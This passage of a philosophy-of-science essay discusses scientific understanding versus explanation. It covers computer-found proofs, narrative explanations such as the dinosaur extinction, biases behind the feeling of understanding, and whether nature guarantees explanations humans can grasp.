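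The committee's use of videos suggests that it doesn't think writing a correct proof is enough to show understanding. But a video is a weak test, since an author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Questions from an audience would be closer to de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because the speaker would have to say what happens when an assumption changes, without time to work it out in detail.

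### Proof first, understanding later

No human had read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof when it first appeared in a computer's output. It is more natural to say that the derivation was complete from the start and that understanding came later than to say that the proof began to explain only once experts had worked through it. But the latter follows if an account must be intelligible to someone *now* to count as an explanation, even if the proof's text stayed the same. Hempel's comparison with proof fits the view that the derivation was already complete. But he was wrong if he thought that understanding is only a psychological extra, because the experts gained something they could use that Lean's certificate had not given them.

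Lawler finds a related gap in de Regt's criterion for phenomena, which requires only that an explanation *exists*. An explanation that nobody has read gives nobody understanding, so someone has to grasp it. Lawler asks whether one person would be enough. The recent proofs make this a practical question, since a handful of experts may understand a result while thousands of others rely on it because Lean accepted it.

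Someone who holds the definition claim can adopt a weaker version, in which an account is an explanation if humans *could* find it intelligible, given enough time and effort. Braverman and colleagues defend a similar view, though they leave open whether the reader has to be human. This version no longer implies that a proof changes its status when someone reads it. However, while a proof is new, nobody may know whether people will ever be able to follow it, and therefore whether it is an explanation.

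The proofs of autumn 2026 do not refute this version, because people simplified or worked through each one within weeks. The four-colour theorem is a harder case. Mathematicians understand the plan of its proof and can check any group of countries, but nobody can keep the whole list of groups in mind. A defender of the weaker claim can say that the proof establishes the theorem without explaining it, and many mathematicians would agree. But they might say the same about the first proof of the formula for 1 + 2 + … + n, which anyone can follow.

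## Narrative explanations and the feeling of understanding

The proof of the four-colour theorem is complete, but nobody can take in all of it. Geologists and evolutionary biologists usually have the opposite problem. They can explain why a species died out with a story any listener can follow, but they have no laws from which to derive the extinction. In 1942 Hempel concluded that such stories are only sketches of explanations, for which scientists still have to supply the laws. In the late 1970s the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused colleagues of telling "just-so stories" about the evolution of human behaviour.

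### How the dinosaurs died out

About 66 million years ago, an asteroid roughly 10 kilometres across hit what is now Mexico's Yucatán peninsula. Soot, dust and sulphur darkened the sky. Plants and plankton stopped growing, the animals that ate them starved, and then so did their predators. About three quarters of all species disappeared, including every dinosaur except some birds.

There is no law that large asteroids kill dinosaurs, and the effect of this one depended heavily on where it landed. Kunio Kaiho and Naga Oshima calculated in 2017 that only about 13 per cent of the Earth's surface had rocks with enough organic matter to produce the soot for a mass extinction. If the asteroid had arrived a few hours earlier or later, it would have hit a different place, and the dinosaurs might have survived.

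Farrell (2024) argues in *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are* that scientists need stories for outcomes that depend on circumstances in this way. The argument builds on the philosopher James Woodward's *interventionist* account, in which X explains Y if changing X, and nothing else, would change Y in a predictable way. Lengthening a flagpole lengthens its shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole, so the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse. Woodward calls a causal relation *stable* if it holds under many background conditions. Heating a sealed canister raises the pressure inside under almost any conditions, so scientists can explain the rise without a story. The relation between an asteroid and the end of the dinosaurs is unstable, so scientists fill in the events between them. On Farrell's account, each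 event they add should make the outcome more probable, given the story so far.

Farrell therefore thinks that the causal links provide the explanation, and that they take the form of a story when they connect a series of one-off events. Several philosophers hold instead that a narrative explains by fitting many events into a coherent whole. Farrell answers that scientists expect any hypothesis to be coherent before they test it.

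Alternative courses of history matter more in some cases than in others. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argues that the First World War would have broken out even without the assassination of Franz Ferdinand, because so many other conditions favoured a war. A detailed story of the assassination therefore explains little about why there was a war at all. But if a fleet loses a battle because its admiral has a stroke, an analysis of the two sides' strength will miss the cause.

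### A letter and some grandchildren

Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, accepts Woodward's account of explanation but thinks it leaves out how stories help us understand. In an example he adapts from David Lewis, Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for X, who gets a job at Cornell, meets a partner there and has children, who later have children of their own. Without the letter, X's grandchildren would not exist. "Lewis's letter caused X's grandchildren to exist" is therefore a correct explanation by interventionist standards, but it will baffle anyone who hears only that sentence. Mentioning the job, the partner and the children removes the puzzle.

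Siegel argues that having more causal information does not fully explain this. Suppose we add instead that Lewis admired X's dissertation, that the post office carried the letter, and that someone on the hiring committee thought highly of Lewis. These facts also answer what-if questions, since the grandchildren would not exist if a thief had shredded the letter. But the listener still cannot see how a letter leads to grandchildren. Siegel concludes that people understand an outcome only if they also grasp the earlier events as *bearing on* it, the way readers see how a story's events lead to its ending. He calls a model that makes this possible *narratively intelligible*.

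As evidence that this is a real mental ability, he cites studies in which people retold a picture-book story about a boy who loses his pet frog and finds it again. The researchers checked whether they realised that the frog at the end was the one that had escaped. Frontotemporal dementia impaired this ability, but amnesia for events in one's own life did not.

An interventionist can reply that the two longer versions contain different information. The details about the dissertation, the post office and the committee all concern how the letter led to the job, so a listener still can't say what would have happened if X had taken the job but never met a partner. The better version covers every stage between the letter and the grandchildren, and that may be the only reason it is easier to understand. The frog studies don't settle this, because they show that people can connect events into a story,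 but not that doing so involves more than knowing what depends on what.

Narrative intelligibility doesn't help anyone tell a true story from a false one. Siegel accepts that people can see events as bearing on an outcome even when no causal link exists. In such cases, they have a sense of understanding but don't understand anything.

### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. People tend to stop looking for an explanation once one feels right, but alchemists had this feeling just as readily, as did the ancient physician Galen when he blamed melancholy on black bile. Trout attributes much of the feeling to two well-known biases, overconfidence and hindsight.

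*Hindsight bias* makes events seem more predictable after they have happened. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Later they asked the same people to recall their answers. Trout reports that 84 per cent showed the bias after three to six months. They typically overestimated the probabilities they had given to outcomes they believed had happened, and underestimated those they had given to outcomes they believed had not.

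This is a particular problem for historical explanations, because the scientist already knows the outcome. Trout takes an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which investigators read the cockpit transcript of a crashed plane and find a tired crew, bad weather and a misunderstood message. The crash then seems to follow from these. But crews are often tired and the weather is often bad, and most such flights land safely. Roese and Vohs (2012) add in *Hindsight Bias* that hindsight bias can fix people's attention on a single causal story when other reasonable ones are available.

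The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about common causes of death and how sure they were. When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they were right, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. At odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right 85 to 90 per cent of the time.

These figures show that people are far too confident, though they were right more often when they were surer. Neither experiment measured the feeling of understanding an explanation. Trout's argument depends on that feeling being a kind of confidence, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. He later added ease of processing as another source of the feeling. Downes (2017) quotes him as writing that "when it comes to mental processing, easier is better liked", so familiar accounts give a stronger sense of understanding whether or not they are true.

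De Regt took Trout to be dismissing understanding itself. In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. He is criticizing the feeling of understanding, which he thinks makes us accept charming falsehoods and leaves us "squeamish about accepting true claims that we don't personally understand". This squeamishness is a problem for the claim that scientific explanations must be intuitive, because people who wait until a theory makes sense to them may reject a true one.

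### Grimm's reply

The philosopher Stephen Grimm replies that Trout judges the feeling of understanding by its most spectacular failures. Ptolemy was wrong about the Earth's place in the universe, but he was presumably right most of the time about why a fire would not light or why a horse was limping. Experiments with children support Grimm's view. Alison Gopnik and her colleagues used a machine that lights up and plays music when certain objects touch it, and children as young as two worked out which objects activated it.

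As de Regt and colleagues summarise Grimm's view, the feeling of understanding is only *conditionally* reliable, depending mainly on whether a person's background beliefs are accurate. For example, someone who believes that the CIA is behind everything suspicious will feel that they understand why their tap water tastes odd. The children did well partly because they had no earlier beliefs about the machine to mislead them.

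Trout could accept most of this, since he grants that the feeling goes with the truth when people have a good theory, but he doubts that the feeling itself contributes anything. In cases like fires and horses, Grimm has the better answer, because people rarely have time to check and their background beliefs are usually good enough. Trout's doubt is harder to answer in new research, where scientists are still finding out which background beliefs are true. For example, Galileo's comparison with the barge made sense to him partly because he already believed that the Moon could not pull on the sea.

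### Explaining a zipper

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a method for comparing how well people think they understand something with how well they can explain it. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated their understanding of how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers, on a 7-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of these, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their first experiment had only 16 participants, all graduate students, but the same pattern appeared in several variations.

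People overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, cooking procedures or the plots of films. So they seem to judge fairly well whether they could retell a story. But a scientific narrative also contains causal links, each of which involves a mechanism. Someone can know that darkness killed the plankton without knowing how long plankton can live without light. That person may know the story of the dinosaurs, as they believe, and still overrate how well they understand it.

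The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* that scientists are prone to the illusion too. He regards peer review as one of science's defences against the illusion, because it exposes a researcher's private insights to criticism.

Later experiments reproduced the drop in ratings but raised doubts about its cause. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, ran three preregistered experiments. In one, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one of them, and rated all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell on average by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes, a small but clear effect. But in all three experiments people also lowered their ratings of things they had not tried to explain. After struggling to explain how a zipper works, for example, they lowered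 their rating of how well they understood how snow forms.

Finding gaps only in what they knew about zippers would give people no reason to change their minds about snow, so they may have come to doubt their knowledge in general. People might also simply give lower ratings the second time, so in two of the experiments Meyers and colleagues added a control group that explained nothing. They still found an effect of explaining, though the groups ended up uneven in size, perhaps because some people quit when they had to write an explanation.

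In a well-known 2013 extension of research on the illusion, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people took less extreme political positions after trying to explain how a policy would work. When other researchers repeated the experiments, participants again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions stayed as extreme as before.

### Adding a brain scan to a bad explanation

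Details that explain nothing can also make an explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble taking the viewpoint of someone who doesn't know it. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

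On a scale from −3 to 3, the average ratings from 81 people without training in neuroscience were:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good explanation | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bad explanation | −0.73 | 0.16 |

People still preferred the good explanations, but the irrelevant neuroscience narrowed the gap by more than half. It also impressed 22 students taking a neuroscience course, but not 48 experts, who found good explanations less satisfying when they contained it. This fits Grimm's view that the feeling of understanding is more reliable in people with accurate background beliefs.

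The added sentences made the explanations longer, and people might simply prefer longer explanations. In 2015 Weisberg's group tested this with 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each independently raised the ratings. In 2016 the group found a similar preference in other sciences, for instance when a biological explanation contained irrelevant chemistry. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that a picture of a brain also makes an article more convincing, but in 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that the picture made little or no difference.

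### Why a fuller story is less likely to be true

Irrelevant neuroscience adds nothing to an explanation, but a detail can also mislead people by making a story hang together better. The probability that two things are both true is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last factor is never more than 1, so A and B together can never be more probable than A. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge otherwise, a mistake they called the *conjunction fallacy*. In their best-known example, Linda is a bright, outspoken woman who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

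Another of their experiments is closer to historical explanation. In 1982 they asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate probabilities for the coming year. One group gave an average probability of 0.14 per cent that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other group gave an average of 0.47 per cent that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though an invasion and a suspension together are only one way a suspension could happen. The invasion provided a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

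Critics objected that people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is *not* a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman spelled out "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent still made the mistake. Other changes help more. In 2010 Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin found that 58 per cent of students made the mistake when they answered alone and unpaid, 33 per cent when a correct answer earned them money, and about 10 per cent when they could also discuss the question in groups of three. So the fallacy is real, but people can often avoid it if they have a reason to think harder and can discuss the question with others.

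This seems to conflict with Farrell's view that a narrative usually gets better as scientists add events, but the two points concern different probabilities. Suppose palaeontologists find the bones of a whole herd in an ancient riverbed. Say that in any given season there was a 10 per cent chance of a flood, and that a flood had a 20 per cent chance of drowning the herd. A flood at night, while the herd was crossing, had only a 1 per cent chance of happening but a 90 per cent chance of drowning the herd. The probability that each story happened and ended with a drowned herd is then:

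a flood: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020

a flood at night during a crossing: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

If the longer story is true, it makes the herd's death much less surprising. But the shorter story is more than twice as likely to be true. It has to be at least as likely as the longer one, because every flood at night is a flood. Details therefore improve an explanation only when scientists have evidence for them. Farrell also judges a narrative by the evidence that its events happened and that such events cause one another.

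### What would have happened otherwise

Roth (2017) explains why narratives can seem impossible to evaluate. A reader can check whether the conclusion of a derivation follows logically from its premises, but it is less clear what connects the events in a story to its ending. A storyteller can make that connection testable by stating what would have happened if an earlier event had been different.

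One vague story about the dinosaurs' extinction is that they had ruled the Earth for a long time, the world was changing around them, and they could not adapt, so the asteroid only finished them off. This story is easy to follow, but almost no evidence could count against it. If fossils showed dinosaurs thriving until the end, a defender could say that their weakness was hidden.

A more testable version includes the volcanoes in India that erupted for hundreds of thousands of years before and after the impact. It says that the dinosaurs lived through the early eruptions and would have survived the later ones too if the asteroid had missed. Nobody can rerun the past without the asteroid, but if this version is right, the worst volcanic warming should not coincide with the extinction. In 2020 Pincelli Hull and colleagues found that a warming of about two degrees, which they linked to volcanic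 gases, began and ended before the impact. In the same year Alfio Chiarenza and colleagues simulated the climate with and without the asteroid. They found that the eruptions alone left places where dinosaurs could live, while the most severe impact scenarios left none.

These results could have contradicted the story, although the simulation depends on assumptions about which climates dinosaurs could tolerate. Palaeontologists still disagree about whether dinosaurs were declining before the impact, partly because few places preserve fossils from that period.

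The impact story was also tested against evidence found after it was proposed, so hindsight could not have shaped the story to fit that evidence. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez, with two colleagues, inferred an asteroid impact from unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in clay from the time of the extinction. Such an asteroid should have left an enormous crater, but nobody knew of one that fitted. In 1991 geologists identified one about 180 kilometres wide in Yucatán. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends that scientists register their predictions in advance and state their theories as formal models, because both make it easier to notice when they understand less than they thought.

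Farrell's main example, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's account of the human mind, is harder to check. Hrdy proposes that our ancestors, unlike chimpanzee mothers, began to share the care of infants. Children could then take longer to grow up and develop larger brains, and evolution favoured those who were good at cooperating and understanding others. If this is right, our ancestors would not have evolved minds like ours without shared care. Chimpanzees fit this claim but are not a test of it, because Hrdy wanted to explain the difference between them and us.

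Other primates provide a better test. Hrdy used studies of living monkeys to connect shared care with tolerance for sharing food. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues gave groups from 15 primate species, including humans, the chance to provide food to others without getting any themselves. The amount of shared infant care in a species was the best predictor of how often its members provided food. This supports one causal link in Hrdy's story. But as Farrell points out, we need separate evidence that shared care arose in the human line at all. Marmosets also share infant care but have small brains, so Hrdy's story works only if something else was already favouring larger brains in our ancestors.

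## Does nature guarantee an explanation that humans can grasp?

There is good evidence that an asteroid wiped out the dinosaurs, and anyone can follow that explanation. Palaeontologists may have been lucky, since the dinosaurs could have died out from thousands of small causes that nobody could keep track of. If nature guarantees that every phenomenon has an explanation humans can grasp, however, luck played no part, and scientists who have not found such an explanation should keep looking.

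### Four things the claim could mean

The claim that nature guarantees an explanation humans can grasp has four versions, each adding something that doesn't follow from the ones before it. The weakest is that nature is regular, so the same conditions always lead to the same result, or at least to the same probabilities. The second adds that short laws cover these regularities, the third that people can derive particular outcomes from the laws in a few steps, and the fourth that the laws and derivations are intuitive.

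A world could have a thousand basic substances, where any given pair always reacts in the same way but no pair's reaction resembles another's. Such a world would be perfectly regular, but its chemistry would be a table of 499,500 separate facts, with no short law to replace it.

In our own world, short laws can require long derivations. Newton's laws of gravitation and motion fit on one line. For two bodies they yield an exact formula for the orbits, but for three bodies nobody has a usable formula that covers every case. Instead, a computer calculates the gravitational forces, moves each body a tiny distance and repeats this millions of times. Small errors also grow, and the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that an error in an inner planet's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 metres after ten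 million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance to the Sun, after a hundred million.

So nobody can derive where the Earth will be by then, but the reason, the tenfold growth, is easy to grasp. Whether something has a short explanation depends partly on the question. A few lines explain why a heated gas presses harder, while the path of a single molecule in that gas depends on billions of collisions a second.

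Short derivations need not be intuitive either. In the interferometer, one detector never fires, which follows from 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, yet people still find it strange. Someone who thinks nature guarantees an explanation that humans can grasp can accept this, because physicists find the interferometer intelligible in de Regt's sense. But regularity and short laws are not enough to establish that guarantee.

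### Most strings have no shorter description

A law saves people from listing facts one by one. A year of hourly tide readings is 8,760 numbers. NOAA's formula replaces them with 75, two for each of its 37 curves plus the average level. This count leaves out the curves' speeds, which are known from astronomy, and the effects of the weather.

Computer scientists study such savings using strings of 0s and 1s. They measure a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program, also written in 0s and 1s, that prints it. Some long strings have very short programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one below. With only five 2s, the result has 65,537 binary digits.

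Most strings are not like this, because there are too few short programs. Take strings of 20 digits, of which there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. To shorten one by 10 digits or more, we need a program of at most 10 digits. The number of such programs is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 512 shrinks by 10 digits or more. The same count for strings of n digits gives

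fraction that shrink by k digits or more < 2^(n−k+1)/2^n = 2/2^k

*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) states the bound without the factor of 2 because it counts only strings that shrink by *more* than a given number of digits. Fewer than one in 2⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 digits, or about one in 6 × 10²⁹, can be shortened by 10 per cent or more. A different programming language would change which strings have short programs, but not the bound.

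The bound counts all possible strings equally, so it does not show that most of nature lacks a short explanation. Observations come from physical processes, and some can be compressed enormously, as the tide readings can. The counting argument shows only that logic alone does not guarantee short laws. Whether they exist depends on nature, so anyone who expects them everywhere needs a reason.

Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that, for any consistent set of axioms, there is a length beyond which nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string has no shorter description. Scientists can discover that a large body of data has a short description, but those who deny that nature guarantees an explanation humans can grasp cannot expect to support their view with a proof that the data has none.

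### A creator, or evolution, that fits minds to the world

One old argument that nature guarantees an explanation humans can grasp is theological. If a rational God designed nature, nature follows a rational plan, and if God also designed human minds to understand that plan, people can understand nature. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) quotes a line from Galileo's *Dialogue* in which nature first arranged things in its own way and then made the human intellect able to understand them.

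The argument depends on the premise about human minds, since a plan can be rational without making sense to us. Locke also believed in an all-wise creator, but he thought bodies operate "in a way wholly above our weak understandings to conceive", as Chomsky notes in *The Mysteries of Nature*. Galileo himself called it a "vain presumption" to think one understands everything.

The same argument can be made with evolution in place of God. Large brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have favoured them unless they helped our ancestors understand the world. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher concludes that any world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. But the premises support only a weaker conclusion. As Boudry and colleagues report, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that natural selection is economical and produces quick solutions to local problems.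 Our ancestors had to anticipate where an antelope would run, but they did not need to understand electrons to survive. They also needed predictions more than explanations. People can, for example, catch a ball without knowing why it falls.

### Wigner's miracle

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner wrote that the usefulness of mathematics in physics looks like a miracle. Newton could verify his law of gravitation only to within about 4 per cent, but it proved accurate to within less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Wigner was more impressed by helium. Heisenberg had drawn his calculation rules from problems that included the old theory of the hydrogen atom, and they made no sense for helium's two electrons. Physicists had meanwhile restated his theory using matrices, tables of numbers that mathematicians had studied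 long before. This version gave helium's lowest energy correctly to one part in ten million.

Concepts that people invented partly for their beauty describe nature so accurately that someone could argue human minds must be well matched to it, but Wigner does not go that far. He points out that the laws of physics cover very little of what we know. Newton's law gives the accelerations of the planets but does not explain why there are planets. It is also simple "only to the mathematician", because acceleration is a rate of change of a rate of change.

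Wigner even doubts that a theory's accuracy shows it to be true. One theory of metals treats their electrons as moving freely, which is false, yet it describes many properties of metals extremely well. He compares physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens every door on the first or second try and begins to wonder whether each door really has only one key. Nobody can know how far the success of mathematics will extend without knowing why it works so well. Wigner ends by hoping that this success will continue.

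### Locality and symmetry

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) suggest a physical reason for part of this success. They ask how neural networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can tell cats from dogs. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale images with a million pixels and 256 shades, and an arbitrary rule for classifying them would need a separate probability for each image. The rules that networks learn must therefore be very unusual.

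Lin and colleagues trace this to physics. Things directly affect only what is next to them (locality), many laws are the same at every place and time (symmetry), and the basic equations rarely contain products of more than four quantities. Suppose a microphone records 1,000 successive air pressures, and we want a formula for how probable each recording is. A formula with no terms more complicated than products of two pressures has 501,501 adjustable numbers. This falls to a few thousand if only neighbouring pressures affect each other directly, and to three if the formula is also the same at every moment.

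This is a good reason to expect short laws in physics, but it does not extend easily to everything people want to explain. Lin and colleagues warn that data from a very simple law can look like a mess if some of the variables are missing, as they usually are in medicine. They also say it makes no sense to speak of symmetries in a variable like "cat". *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the interesting question is how networks find functions that recognise dog-sized objects from pixel-sized input. Such a function may have far fewer parameters than an arbitrary one and still have millions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that humans can understand what networks learn therefore needs other support.

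### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of the guarantee claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He starts from universal computers, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. According to a review of the book on the website Fourmilab, Deutsch sees humans as similarly universal. They are "universal explainers" who can keep proposing and criticising explanations, and can build whatever instruments and computers they need. On this view, any physical process is computable in principle, so no part of nature should be beyond human understanding.

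In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, the astrophysicist Martin Rees accepts the point about computing but denies that computing something amounts to understanding it. His example is the Mandelbrot set. A complex number c belongs to the set if the results stay bounded when one starts from zero and repeatedly squares the result and adds c. A few lines of code can draw the set, but as Rees says in Edge's *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?* (2014), nobody given only the rule could visualise the intricate shape it produces.

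Deutsch could reply that we can understand the set without visualising it. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that it is in one piece. This is fair, but the universality of computers does not guarantee such insights. It guarantees only that a person with enough time and paper could carry out every step of a computation. Someone could in principle check all of Appel and Haken's groups of countries this way and still not see why four colours are enough.

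Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* reports another of his arguments, that accepting limits on our understanding is like returning to a belief in magic. But something can be beyond our understanding without being magical. To use Rees's example, chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make electrons magical. Deutsch also told Scientific American, in *Is Science Infinite?*, that nothing "worth understanding" will always remain a mystery. Unless he can say in advance what is worth understanding, no failure to understand something could count against this claim.

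### McGinn's argument about consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argues that people will never explain how the brain produces consciousness. He calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron.

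McGinn assumes that some natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness, but argues that people cannot discover it. Through introspection they are aware of their experiences, but not of how these depend on the brain. They can perceive the brain only as an object in space, and he thinks that no spatial property could make the link intelligible. Scientists can infer things they do not perceive, but he argues that they form the concepts they need by extending what they observe, as when they arrived at the concept of molecules by imagining very small objects. In his view, scientists will only ever need more physical concepts to explain physical data about the brain, so they will never arrive at the property that explains consciousness. McGinn does not think this property is miraculous, and allows that a very different kind of mind might understand it easily.

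Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, reply that he confuses being unable to find a true theory with being unable to grasp it intuitively. His evidence is mostly that the problem bewilders people, but physicists found quantum theory even though it bewilders people too.

This works against McGinn's later book, from which Vlerick and Boudry take most of their quotations. But his 1989 argument about how scientists form concepts does concern whether they can *find* the theory. That argument relies on a weak premise, that new concepts extend what people observe. Quantum amplitudes do not resemble anything physicists had observed, and McGinn grants that mathematical concepts do not seem to depend on perception or introspection.

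Vlerick and Boudry defend science by allowing that people might have a true theory that nobody can grasp, so their reply contradicts the guarantee claim. How much they concede depends on what "grasp" means. Boudry and colleagues use the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians find it intelligible, though not intuitive. They may be unable to picture one, but they can derive that it has 16 corners and 32 edges and work out its projections in three dimensions.

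### Brains for medium-sized objects

Yudkowsky's point that evolution fitted our intuitions to everyday objects also suggests a more general argument against the claim that nature guarantees an explanation humans can grasp. The argument is that since our senses cannot detect neutrinos, we have no reason to expect our brains to be able to understand them. Deutsch states and rejects this argument in a passage reproduced in Nat Eliason's *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*.

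Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago and report that humans will never understand curved space, because none of them has ever been near a truly massive object. Human brains have changed little since then, yet people developed general relativity. They did so using mathematics, the work of earlier generations, and writing, which stores more than anyone can remember. Instruments helped in other fields. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the Sun from the spectrum of its light.

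Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to make progress harder, but not to stop it at a definite point. They argue that a pessimist would have to show that no combination of aids to understanding, including those not yet invented, could ever help. That is hard to show, but it is also hard to prove that nature guarantees an explanation humans can grasp, because a single phenomenon that nobody could ever grasp would refute the claim. Boudry and colleagues do not accept that claim.

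Their reply also changes what it means for humans to grasp something. They attribute understanding of the Higgs boson's discovery to the scientific community as a whole, because probably no single physicist understands every detail of it. If understanding can be spread over thousands of people and their computers, the claim that nature guarantees a graspable explanation becomes easier to defend but weaker. A computer that follows three bodies through millions of steps would then contribute to our grasp of their motion, even if nobody could see why one of them was eventually thrown out.

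### The problems scientists choose

The record of scientific success that optimists often cite is selective, because textbooks mostly describe problems that scientists solved, and scientists chose many of these because they looked solvable. Wigner considers it crucial that Galileo restricted his experiments on falling to relatively heavy bodies, which air resistance hardly affects. Someone who studied falling leaves instead might not have found a law.

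Suppose that only 100 out of 1,000 phenomena have explanations that people can grasp, and that scientists find 80 of these explanations. A textbook of those 80 would contain only explanations that people can grasp. It would look much the same if all 1,000 phenomena had such explanations, so the textbook is little help in deciding between the two possibilities.

This selection effect does not explain all of science's success. Astronomers could not choose Neptune's position, and physicists could not choose the energy of helium. Such cases are good evidence that short laws hold beyond the problems that suggested them, but much weaker evidence that they hold for problems scientists gave up on or never tried.

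### Predictable but not understandable

Machine learning lets people make predictions about some of these harder problems without first finding a law. David Weinberger, who writes about technology and philosophy, thinks this may teach us something about the world. In Aeon's *Our world is a black box: predictable but not understandable*, he imagines a medical model in which a pattern of veins in the retina is a sign of future arthritis, but only if 50 other factors have particular values, which can depend on one another. Nobody could state this as a usable rule, and the only way to apply it would be to run the model.

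Weinberger suggests that such models work because the world is like this too. He accepts that there are laws but thinks the particulars overwhelm them. To apply the law of gravitation fully to a falling coin, we would have to account for the pigeons that stir up the air and the pull of distant stars. On this view, the fact that nobody can explain the models is "not a drawback but a truth", and the world is "the real black box".

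People can sometimes predict what they do not understand, but a phenomenon may have an explanation humans can grasp even when the model that predicts it is opaque. Suppose someone trains a large neural network on a century of tide readings from one harbour. It might forecast next week's tides very well, though its weights would look like millions of unrelated numbers. The Moon's gravity would still explain why the water rises twice a day.

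The success of these models is evidence that the particulars have a pattern. If they had none, almost no model much smaller than its data could reproduce them, by the counting argument, and what a model learned from old cases would not help with new ones. The pattern may still take millions of numbers to write down, more than anyone can keep in mind. In a later article, Weinberger goes further and writes that inexplicability, unlike explicability, is a property of the universe. But whether something is explicable depends on who is asking and what they want to know. The harbour master may not know why the network predicts 3.12 metres for Tuesday afternoon rather than 3.15, and still understand why there are tides.

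## What is hidden in an opaque model, and does it prevent understanding?

Astronomers had explained the tides long before anyone could train a network to predict them. But researchers also train networks to predict things that nobody has explained, such as which people will develop schizophrenia. If such a network predicts well, researchers may have learned only *that* something will happen, or they may also be able to learn why.

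### The physicist and the loan model

One defence of opaque models is that established science is no easier to follow. Suppose a layperson asks a physicist why she believes in the Higgs boson, a particle discovered at CERN in 2012. She can answer that theory predicted it and experiments found it, but this conveys her confidence and explains very little. To follow the real explanation, the layperson would have to start with a physics degree, and it may take ten years. Now suppose a bank's neural network recommends a loan. The bank could offer a friendly summary, or a full account involving hundreds of billions of parameters, which a person could follow only after years of studying that one network. According to this argument, we call physics explainable only because some specialists assure us that they understand it.

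The argument is right that being able to inspect something does not make it explainable. Anyone with access to a network can read every weight and still learn almost nothing about why it produces its results. A physicist can give her reasons even though nobody can read them off her brain. The argument is also right that a good explanation shows what would have changed the result.

Some versions of it wrongly use the Higgs boson to connect particle physics with gravity, so the layperson would have to master general relativity too. Boge and de Regt point out in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that the Standard Model, the theory that predicted the boson, has no model of gravity. The boson is part of the theory's account of how elementary particles get their mass.

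Parts of the real explanation are also fairly short. A Higgs boson sometimes decays into two photons. If their energies are E₁ and E₂ and the angle between their paths is θ, the mass M of the particle that produced them follows from

M² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

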